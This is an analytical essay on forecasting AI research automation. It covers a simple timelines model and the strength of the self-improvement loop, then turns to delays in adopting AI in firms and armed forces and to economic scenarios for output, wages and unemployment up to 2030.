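METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* sets out a model with eight parameters, which Thomas Kwa built in about 15 hours. The model does not use the time horizon, and it treats coding and research judgement as one kind of work. Its equations amount to

research output = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ

growth rate of S = research output / S^k

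f = 1 / [1 + (E / (C × S))^v].

L is the human research staff, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does 75% of all tasks, the same staff can put four times as much work into each of the others. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases as capability rises. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power.

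Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In a rough calculation using the midpoints of Kwa's ranges (37.5% for f and 2.85 for 1/v), reaching 99% automation requires about two million times more effective compute. At the initial combined growth of 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. Kwa's simulations, which include the slower growth in computing power, give a median date of mid- or late 2032. By 2035, most of them have 300 to 3,000 times the research output.

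The huge research output in 2035 depends on companies continuing to add chips and people, because acceleration in this model is not self-sustaining. The strength of AI's help, m, cannot exceed α × v. Even with the most favourable values in Kwa's ranges, that limit is about 0.23, which is below his lowest value for k, 0.3. If a war or an investment slump stopped companies from adding more chips and people, progress would slow, even with 99% of the research automated.

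The date is most sensitive to k and v. Setting k at 0.9, near the top of its range, still gives 2034, and Kwa finds that only high k and slow automation together push the date beyond 2036. He deliberately made some cautious assumptions, such as that AI never automates everything. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That conclusion is too strong for a quick model whose parameters METR describes as "basically educated guesses". Kwa also thinks testing the model on past data is probably not feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

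### Whether experiments need too much computing power

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. If research needs chips and labour in fairly fixed proportions, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

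In Kwa's model, 99% automation lets people put 100 times as much work into each remaining task, but research output rises only 2.6-fold if α is about 0.21, the middle of his range. The AI Futures Model's estimate is more uncertain. Its 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold, which covers both sceptical and optimistic views.

One reply is that laboratories could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Another is that better judgement gets more out of each experiment, so AI could speed up research even with a fixed supply of chips. The second reply is more convincing, since human researchers already differ a lot in judgement, but it depends on an ability that is hard to measure. Kwa argues that the exact formula matters little because the ratio of labour to computing power changes by only 10- to 100-fold in the years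 he models. Attempts to measure how well labour can replace chips have been inconclusive so far.

Training runs may also be a bottleneck. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme model of this dependence on compute, capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and S, the quality of the algorithms. Once S exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capability until developers have more chips. However, developers may have focused on methods for large systems because they expected to get more chips, and might have found different methods if the supply had been fixed. In a scenario with an export ban on chips, it is therefore unclear whether the ban would stop progress or only redirect it.

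### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the loop's current strength. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would speed up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition is

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability from better software) > 1.

The product on the left corresponds to m/k in the minimal equation. They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

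They estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which puts the loop's strength at about 0.56, too low to sustain acceleration.

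That conclusion is fragile. The table recalculates the strength with other figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Their values | 0.56 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research costs | 0.19 |
| Both changes | 0.39 |

A higher estimate of software progress alone would reverse the result, while counting the fourfold gain only for labour would make the loop far weaker. The second change is well justified because staff surveys cover people's own work, not the whole research process. So the loop seems more likely than not to be below the threshold, but the 9% could easily be off by a factor of two or three. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

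By the earlier formula, even a strength of 0.56 would eventually make software progress 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help, as long as companies kept adding chips and researchers.

The strength is probably rising too. The AI Futures Project cites Anthropic surveys in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If capability rose 15 points a year, as in the recent trend, uplift grew about 13% per point, which is close to the threshold. But Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, which would lower that figure. The earlier survey also covered only 30 people, all heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

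### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Most of the data come from the companies themselves. The DeepLearning.AI article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code. Each Anthropic engineer now adds about eight times as much code as in 2024. But when code takes less effort to write, engineers also write things that were not worth their time before, so research has probably sped up by much less.

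OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers evidently find the tools useful, but their spending does not measure research output.

AI models get mixed results on tests of research skill. Anthropic compared Claude models' choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Recent models also beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with budgets of up to $10,000.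 People had already made the training 33 times faster, and the AI agents added little, according to The Decoder. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots picking apples. If the robots can reach only the low branches, their early harvest is weak evidence of how much they will pick later.

More direct evidence came in autumn 2026, when METR investigated how much AI was accelerating work inside Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own research work and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The case for acceleration also relies on unreleased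 models, since a single jump at Mythos Preview could explain the data if only public models are counted.

This is newer than the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues and makes a weak loop less plausible. It does not show that the loop has crossed the threshold, since a loop strength of 0.5 would be enough to double the pace in the long run. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again after METR's report.

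The strongest contrary evidence comes from OpenAI's internal tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of these tasks that AI can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two findings by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but much more slowly at tasks where success is hard to define. AI research might then accelerate for years before most employers or armed forces noticed much difference.

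## Delays between a new capability and its use in firms and armed forces

An engineer at an AI company can use a new system on the day it finishes training, while a hospital or an air force may be using one it bought two years ago. A scenario therefore needs a second path alongside the capability path, showing how many people use AI at each date and how good their systems are. An analyst who leaves out this second path assumes that every firm and military unit uses the best existing system.

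### From the laboratory to the statistics

Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages. The first, capability existence, begins when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. By the second, operational deployment, people have built that ability into widely used products or working routines. The third, societal transformation, begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

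The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues warn planners not to assume the historical gaps will hold for AI.

User numbers are weak evidence of how people work, though. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that ChatGPT apparently took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. They use "deployment" more narrowly than Sarma and colleagues, to mean putting a capability into a product that people can open. They call actual use of the capability "diffusion".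 Delays can arise while developers turn models into products, while individuals learn to use them, and while organisations and laws adjust.

Some of these delays are easier to remove than others. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically, so a single product update removed most of that delay. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

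### How many firms use AI, and for how much

Adoption of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly because few people have seen the technology work, speeds up as they copy one another, and slows when most of those who want it have it. If the number of new users in each period is proportional both to existing users and to those still to come, the share of users A at time t is

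A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

The logistic curve A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) models the share of firms or armed forces using a capability at time t. K is the final share, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of K, and r sets the speed. The ratio A / (K − A) grows at the constant rate r, so an analyst who assumes a value for K needs only two observations to draw the whole curve.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports US Census Bureau survey data showing that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The expected share six months later was 22%. If every firm eventually adopts AI, extrapolating from these figures gives 50% adoption at the end of 2028 and 90% in 2033. If adoption stops at 60% of firms, the shares on those dates are 43% and 58%. The two projections differ by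 only seven points after three years, so early surveys are little help in choosing between them.

The 18% also covers very different users. It includes firms that use AI only to write advertisements, and 57% of adopters use it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Weighting firms by employment raises the share to 32%, because large firms adopt more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share is 50% to 60%. A scenario about national output should start from the weighted figure, because a bank with 50,000 staff affects output more than a bakery does. Even the weighted figure misses some use, because employees sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it.

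Working hours spent using AI measure the depth of adoption better than the number of users does. According to Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but people use it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people produce about 25% more in each hour they use it. Doctors' use of AI is also widespread but often shallow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites a survey in which most American doctors used AI, though for many this meant tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

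All these figures describe weaker systems than those now on sale, so they may be out of date. A study of the Danish labour market, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found minimal effects through early 2024. By March 2026, Imas thought that the newest national data, after a large upward revision, showed signs of gains from AI (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). If he is right, the third stage began within about four years of ChatGPT's release, far sooner than with electricity. One revised set of figures is weak evidence for that, because productivity rises and falls for many other reasons.

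### How far behind the systems in use are

The adoption curve counts users, but a scenario also has to set the quality of their systems. Suppose the capability of the best system, C(t), doubles every D months. A user whose systems are L months old works with the capability of L months ago. Relative to the frontier, that is

C(t − L) / C(t) = 2^(−L/D).

The table shows the result if the time horizon doubles every seven months, which is METR's long-run figure, and if it doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest.

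| Age of the systems in use | Share of frontier capability, D = 7 months | Share of frontier capability, D = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% |
| 12 months | 30% | 12.5% |
| 24 months | 9% | 1.6% |
| 36 months | 3% | 0.2% |

If the frontier time horizon is twelve hours, a two-year-old system can do tasks of about 67 minutes when the doubling time D is seven months, but only 11 minutes when D is four months. Faster progress also widens the gap between users with different delays, which matters when they are rival states. With delays of 12 and 24 months, the first user's systems have a time horizon 3.3 times as long as the second's at D = 7 and 8 times as long at D = 4.

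With a constant delay, the user's capability still doubles every D months, but each doubling arrives later. Progress in use slows down or speeds up only when the delay changes. If the delay L grows by g months each month, capability in use doubles every D / (1 − g) months. A customer who rents AI over the internet and lets the supplier replace the model keeps g at zero. An organisation that installs a model and never updates it has g equal to 1, so its capability stops growing.

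These ratios of a test measure don't carry over to output or fighting power. An accounting firm whose tasks all take under an hour may lose very little by using a system with 9% of the frontier horizon, while a firm that needs eight-hour tasks done may get nothing from it.

Software development shows how far output can lag behind capability even when people adopt quickly. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes research on 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. Much of the extra code may be of little use. In another dataset, from volunteers who logged their sessions, only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into the versions that developers saved.

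A simple calculation makes the 30% plausible. Studies from before the arrival of coding agents found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Suppose the share is 26%, and AI makes that part eight times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Each job then takes about 23% less time, so a team can finish about 30% more jobs. Making the coding instant would raise the gain only to 35%. The calculation uses lines of code as a measure of speed, which is crude, but it shows why a large improvement in the model could have little effect on what customers receive.

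### Fielding AI in armed forces

Armed forces have to complete more steps than most firms before they can use a new system. They have to buy it, test it, connect it to existing equipment and train people to use it. In interviews for OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), senior figures in American national security often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person with a wired-shut jaw at a feast.

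*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) lists common reasons why a working model fails to become a working weapon. The data that engineers used to build the model may be unavailable when soldiers need to run it, the model may never leave the laboratory, or its users may get too little training to use it as planned. Usually one organisation runs the computers, another builds the models and a third puts them into operation, and in armed forces these tend to work in isolation. An enemy can also attack any of these steps. Little good data on warfare exists to train models on, so progress on military tasks may at first be slower than D suggests.

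The lag formula also shows which part of the delay is most worth shortening. Suppose, for illustration, that an army needs 12 months to buy, test and install a model, and then keeps it for three years. With D at seven months, the model has 30% of frontier capability when it enters service and 0.9% just before its replacement arrives. Halving the 12 months would raise that low point to 1.6%, while keeping the 12 months but replacing the model every year would raise it to 9%. A contract that allows frequent updates would therefore help more than a faster first purchase, provided that the army can test each update in time.

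War can greatly shorten these steps. Russian jamming could cut the radio link between Ukraine's remotely piloted drones and their operators. According to Grossman and Goldman, Ukraine reportedly solved this with software that locks onto a patch of pixels in the camera image. The operator hands over control outside the range of the jammers, and the drone steers itself to the target. The American start-up Auterion and the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone partnered to mass-produce drones with such software.

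This was a quick response to an urgent problem, but the basic technique had been available in more expensive systems since the 1970s. It was good enough for the task, although a system that old would be worthless by the formula. Only its price and the need for it had changed. Grossman and Goldman conclude that a force doesn't need the most advanced model if it can get an adequate one into operation.

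Large platforms are at the other extreme. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, so that ten years bring a century's worth of advances. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines is first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of what planners expected by the end of that vessel's service life.

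The example is deliberately extreme, and it leaves out the time the other side would need to turn the science into sensors, build them in large numbers and spread them across an ocean. But even if that took twenty years, the sensors would arrive in 2060, and the hypothetical implies that the last submarine would serve until about 2080. A long fielding delay limits what an attacker gains from AI, but equipment that stays in service for decades is still exposed to whatever the attacker eventually fields.

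A scenario should give each kind of military use its own delay. A cyber unit that rents or runs the latest models might be months behind the frontier, while a submarine fleet might be decades behind. Pruet and colleagues propose a helpful measure, the time from a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose until the capacity is online. This covers only the computing, so the scenario also has to add time for integration and training.

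### Whether better AI shortens the wait

Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays to stay long even if capability rises fast, because most of the barriers lie outside the AI systems. Improving a model does not change a licensing law or settle a disagreement between two departments over a new way of working. In some fields, competition may also cancel out the gains. If the lawyers on both sides of a dispute can write more documents in the same time, neither client is necessarily better off.

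Narayanan and Kapoor make the same case about software, a field with few regulations. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing the plan and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for. AI has shortened the execution, but they argue that the other two parts resist automation for reasons unrelated to capability. That claim is too strong, because they also write that today's AI is so unreliable that shipping untested code would threaten a company's survival, and unreliability is a limit of capability. As AI makes fewer mistakes, engineers should spend less time checking its work.

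A second argument for expecting delay is that societies can decide to keep people accountable through professional norms, liability and law, even when machines could do the work alone. The delay is then partly a policy choice, so an analyst can vary it between scenarios. A government that fears a rival may choose differently from one that worries mainly about consumer safety.

Slow adoption could also hold back capability. Narayanan argues in his slides that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If that is right, a longer L leads to a longer D, so an analyst cannot set the two independently.

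Sarma and colleagues describe an opposing view, that highly capable systems would remove the barriers themselves. They could adapt to an organisation's habits, learn on the job and solve the technical problems of introducing them, while competition pushed firms and states to let them. Today's adoption figures come from systems that could not do these things, so they cannot rule this view out, but there is also no direct evidence for it yet.

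The two camps disagree less about the next few years than their reputations suggest. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind AI 2027 agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agree that if someone develops and deploys such systems within ten years, the view of AI as a normal technology will have failed or stopped being useful.

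Both camps could therefore accept the same delay in the early years of a scenario, but much depends on how the delay changes afterwards. Suppose D is four months and the delay falls from 24 months to 3 within a year. Under the lag formula, users gain 33 months of progress in those 12 months, and the capability of their systems rises about 300-fold, compared with 8-fold if the delay had stayed at 24 months. With D at seven months, it rises 26-fold instead of 3.3-fold. Unused progress accumulates while adoption is slow, so a scenario with long delays can still contain a very abrupt change if something removes them.

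Sarma and colleagues doubt that current adoption data can settle the dispute, since fast uptake and small economic effects fit either view. A more informative study would follow one kind of work through several generations of AI, recording how long each generation takes to enter routine use and how much finished work results. If the delay shrank with each generation while laws and budgets stayed the same, that would support the idea that AI speeds up its own adoption. If code output kept multiplying but software releases barely rose, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

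They want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system that warns when agents cross the capability thresholds needed for real-world impact in a given field. For such a test, researchers could then time how long the impact takes to follow. In armed forces, a comparable test would be whether units that use AI for integration and testing field their next model sooner than similarly equipped units that don't.

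Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Faster progress inside laboratories, such as METR found at Anthropic, brings that closer, but it is evidence about D. Their claim about adoption concerns L, and customers can remain two years behind a laboratory even if it doubles its pace.

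## From automated tasks to output, wages and unemployment

An economic model can project output, wages and unemployment from assumptions about how capable AI is at each date and how much people use it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does this for the United States up to 2030. It presents three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme change, and attaches no probabilities to them.

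The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, is part of a company that sells the technology under study. Anton Korinek, who also works at the University of Virginia, is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Charles Jones's 1995 equation for innovation underlies the models of AI research described earlier. Another author, Peter McCrory, co-wrote the study of Claude use that supplies one of the model's starting values. These ties are a good reason to check the inputs. The paper makes this fairly easy, because it lists a source or basis for every parameter and comes with an online tool, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, where readers can enter their own assumptions.

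### Five paths and a production function

The model divides the economy into a huge number of task instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and the review of one contract is an instance. Total output Y combines them all:

Y = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here yᵢ is the output of instance i, ωᵢ is its share of spending before AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, so tasks are hard to swap for one another. Either a worker or capital can perform each instance, and the cheaper one does the work. Capital includes the computers that run AI.

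AI can take over or assist with tasks in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. It has no direct effect on the tasks of the other 38%, who include electricians and construction workers.

Five paths then define a scenario. The table gives their values at the start of 2030.

| Path | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
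| m: share of workers' tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| d: share of those tasks actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| a: productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| ψ: share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| ρ: new human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying m by d gives the share of workers' tasks that AI performs, which is 4%, 12% or 30%. Labour receives 60% of income before AI, so the gain in total factor productivity is roughly

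0.6 × m × d × a,

with a in logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80). For the substantial scenario that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. This is Acemoglu's multiplication with inputs that change over time, and the modest scenario's 0.7% is close to his ten-year estimate. For the scenarios themselves, Korinek and colleagues solve the equations exactly.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
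|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Average wage compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
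| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

For comparison, American economic growth peaked at 4.7% in 1999, during the dot-com boom. Annual unemployment peaked at just under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Capital and the average wage

In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by about 3% and GDP by more than 8%. Most of the difference comes from investment. Automation moves work from people to machines, so firms buy more machines, and the larger capital stock raises output further.

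How much capital they get depends on its supply. In the main case, every 1% rise in the rental price of capital brings forth 3% more of it. If capital is scarce, its price rises and its owners keep more of the gain. To a first approximation,

change in the average wage ≈ m × d × a − ⅔ × rise in the rental price of capital.

If the rental price of capital stayed constant, the average wage would rise with productivity no matter how many tasks AI took over, but it can fall if capital is scarce.

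| Extra capital for a 1% rise in its price | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main case) | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

Whether wages rise or fall thus depends on a number that nobody has measured for an AI boom. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would provide less than 3%. They chose 3% because investors around the world finance computing equipment and builders can install it in a year or two. That is plausible for data centres, but the model has only one kind of capital, so it assumes an equally generous supply of everything else a fast-growing economy needs. The top row therefore deserves as much attention as the main case.

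### Layoffs and job search

Cognitive workers whose tasks disappear have to find other work, and the model tracks them month by month. It assumes that in a year their wage falls only halfway to the level at which employers would want all of them, so firms lay people off. If the wage fell to that level immediately, nobody would lose a job.

Workers who lose their jobs then search in both groups of occupations, but less effectively outside their own. In normal times, an hour of searching there is 17% as effective as an hour spent looking for familiar work, which matches past American data on job changes. The substantial scenario lowers this to 8% and the extreme one to 4%. Korinek and colleagues cannot estimate these two lower figures, since AI has not yet displaced a significant share of workers. They reason that finding work gets harder when a large part of a profession is searching at once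 for jobs that other employers have yet to create.

How quickly wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, cognitive pay is 42% below its no-AI path and only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. With very rigid wages, pay is 2.8% above that path and 24% are unemployed. The same assumptions about AI can therefore lead to a forecast of mass unemployment or one of collapsing professional salaries.

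Slow job search also reduces output. Applying the paper's formulas for full employment and free movement of workers to the extreme scenario's inputs gives GDP about 43% above the no-AI path, compared with 32% in the scenario itself.

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost what it would have been without AI, and nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income on its no-AI path and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. Compensation is harder if AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as in the extreme one, and capital is scarce. GDP then rises by 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers takes 84% of the gain.

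### Why the paths separate after 2027

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI can affect 14% of workers' tasks, according to the data on Claude use, and people use it for 10% of instances of those tasks, based on Census surveys of firms. Both shares, m and d, then follow S-shaped curves to their 2030 values. Multiplying them gives the share of tasks that AI performs at each date.

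| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| January 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| January 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The modest and extreme scenarios are about five percentage points apart at the start of 2028 and 26 points apart two years later. This late divergence is partly a result of the method, because curves that start from the same point have to be close together at first. A sudden jump in capability in 2027 would separate the scenarios sooner, but smooth curves can't represent one.

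Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast capability, adoption and productivity are rising, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Anthropic's economists warn that other economic shocks could obscure the early signals. GDP is therefore a poor early indicator. Direct measurements of m and d would be much more useful, because by January 2028 AI does more than three times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one.

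The same curves imply that 15% growth could not last. If the extreme paths continued, AI would perform about 51% of workers' tasks in 2032 and 60% in 2034, close to the model's ceiling of 62%. Growth would then slow unless machines also learned to do physical work.

### Public expectations

To compare the scenarios with what people expect, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Just over half (52%) expected that AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39% expected that it would be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then. Another 40% said that AI would never make such a discovery.

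Running each person's answers through the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario's 8.3%. For the middle half of respondents, the gain ranges from 3% to 19%. The match between the medians is weaker evidence than it looks because only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and the model used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey did not ask about, including the supply of capital. The median respondent also expected more capable AI than that scenario assumes, but less outright replacement of workers.

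### What the model leaves out

Several omissions probably make the disruption look too small. In the model, unemployed people do not cut their spending, so layoffs cannot cause a recession. Workers who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of their new group, although studies of past layoffs found losses of 10 to 20% among displaced workers who found new jobs. The model also leaves out financial crises and political reactions.

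Other omissions make growth look too small. Robots in the model do not improve, which is largely why the projection stops at 2030. AI raises the research budget, because research receives a set share of a larger GDP, but the resulting discoveries do not let AI take over more tasks. Even in the extreme scenario, the extra research leaves the economy's stock of ideas only 0.6% above its no-AI path in 2030. Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects a likely lower bound and say that the analyst has to add any gains from recursive self-improvement to the capability path, a, by hand. That path is therefore exogenous, and the extreme scenario is not an upper limit on how much AI could raise growth.

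### How unautomated tasks hold back output

An elasticity below 1 means that the tasks AI cannot do restrain everything else. Suppose people do all the work in an economy and AI makes a share s of their tasks completely free. With an elasticity of 0.5, and workers who can move freely to the remaining tasks, output grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)².

If a fifth of tasks become free, the workers who did them move to the other four fifths, where 1.25 times as much work (1/0.8) now gets done. Each unit of that work also yields 1.25 times as much output, because it comes with an unlimited supply of the free tasks. Together, these effects multiply output by 1.56. If half of all tasks become free, output quadruples. If the displaced workers stay idle, output is only 1.25 times as high in the first case and twice as high in the second.

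For other elasticities below 1, the exponent 2 becomes 1/(1 − σ).

| Elasticity σ | A fifth of tasks free | Half of tasks free | Nine tenths of tasks free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.35 times | 2.5 times | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 1.56 times | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 2.4 times | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 or more | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

No real task is entirely free, so the last row is only a mathematical case. Still, the table shows how much the results depend on σ, whose value economists have not settled. The value of 0.5 goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. They vary capital supply and wage rigidity in their robustness checks, but not σ.

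The elasticity of substitution, σ, has only a modest effect in these scenarios. Under the full-employment formulas, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the extreme scenario's GDP gain from about 43% to about 48%. The difference is small because AI cuts the cost of the tasks it performs in that scenario by only about half. The elasticity becomes decisive in longer scenarios, where AI does most tasks at almost no cost.

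### Wages as automation nears completion

Korinek and Suh had already studied that later period in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can perform increasingly complex tasks over time. Automation takes work away from people, which lowers wages. It also makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital raises the value of the work that people still do. Wages rise or fall depending on which effect is faster.

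A small calculation shows how the race works. Suppose machines can do a share s of all tasks, the elasticity is 0.5, and there are enough machines to match K times the present workforce. As long as people do only the remaining tasks,

output = 1 / [s²/K + (1 − s)²]

wage = (1 − s)² × output².

Both equal 1 before automation. When machines can do everything, a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work would earn.

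| Share of tasks machines can do | Output, K = 10 | Wage, K = 10 | Output, K = 100 | Wage, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 90% | 11 | 1.2 | 55 | 31 |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 101 | 1 |

With ten workforces' worth of machines, the wage peaks at around 70% automation and then loses most of its gain. With a hundred workforces' worth, it is still very high at 90% automation. In both cases it falls back to 1 at full automation. These numbers are illustrative, but they match Korinek and Suh's result that full automation makes wages collapse however much people save. Rising wages early in a scenario therefore don't guarantee high wages later.

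Machines eventually take over all work if there is an upper limit to how complex tasks can be; otherwise they keep automating more of it without ever finishing. Korinek and Suh include one scenario in which full automation takes 20 years and another in which it takes five, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Korinek adds in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may decline even without full automation if machines take over tasks faster than capital accumulates.

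### Growth that pays for more AI

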